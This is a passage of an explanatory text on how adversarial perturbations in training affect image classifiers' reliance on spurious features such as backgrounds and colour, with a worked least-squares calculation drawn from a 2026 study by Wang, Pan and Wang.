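They also compared two kinds of distribution shift. Blurring or adding noise to images degrades both objects and backgrounds, and the perturbed models lost about the same proportion of their accuracy as ordinary ones. On ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed in unusual positions and places, the perturbed models lost a larger proportion than ordinary ones. ObjectNet changes rotation and viewpoint as well as background, so this test alone can't establish that backgrounds caused the larger loss, and the background swaps are more direct evidence.

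The reverse effect also occurred when the researchers tinted images in a small benchmark so that colour partly revealed the class. On perturbed test images with the same link between colour and class, a stronger link produced higher accuracy. Using a spurious link can be a good defence against small perturbations when the link also holds in the test data, which helps explain why training against such perturbations can encourage models to rely on it.

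### When perturbations reduce reliance

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions under which ℓ∞ perturbations help. In their model, the core attribute always equals the label, and the spurious attribute matches the label at a rate ζ. The classifier sees a noisy measurement of each attribute. A feature is more "separable" when this measurement makes the attribute's two values easier to distinguish. To keep the analysis manageable, they train a classifier on clean data, use it to perturb the data once, and train a second classifier on the result. They test the second classifier on clean data in which the spurious attribute carries no information about the label.

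With ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.01, the second classifier did better than the first over a wide range of separabilities when the spurious correlation was moderate. When the correlation was severe, it did better if the core feature was more separable than the spurious feature, and worse if it was less separable. With ℓ₂ perturbations, there was no consistent region of improvement. Simulations of the two-stage procedure and of ordinary adversarial training gave similar patterns.

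A calculation for a least-squares classifier shows where the ℓ∞ pattern comes from. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the average strengths of the core and spurious measurements when each attribute points to the correct label, with equal noise in both. Because the spurious attribute sometimes points the wrong way, its average support for the correct label is only (2ζ − 1)μ₂. An ℓ∞ perturbation subtracts the same amount ε from both averages, so the weight on the spurious feature relative to the core one is proportional to

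$$\frac{(2\zeta-1)\mu_2-\epsilon}{\mu_1-\epsilon}.$$

Subtracting the same amount from both averages reduces the smaller one by a larger proportion. Take μ₁ = 1, μ₂ = 2 and ε = 0.1, which makes the spurious feature easier to read. If ζ is 0.7, the ratio falls from 0.80 to 0.78, and the classifier relies a little less on the spurious feature. If ζ is 0.95, the ratio rises from 1.80 to 1.89, and the classifier relies on that feature a little more.

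The amount of bias in the training data can therefore reverse a perturbation's effect. Wang, Pan and Wang tested only synthetic data, because separability is hard to measure or adjust in real images. Until someone can measure it, an analyst can't use their condition to predict whether adversarial training will help on a given set of photographs. The analyst would have to test the model on images that break the suspected link.
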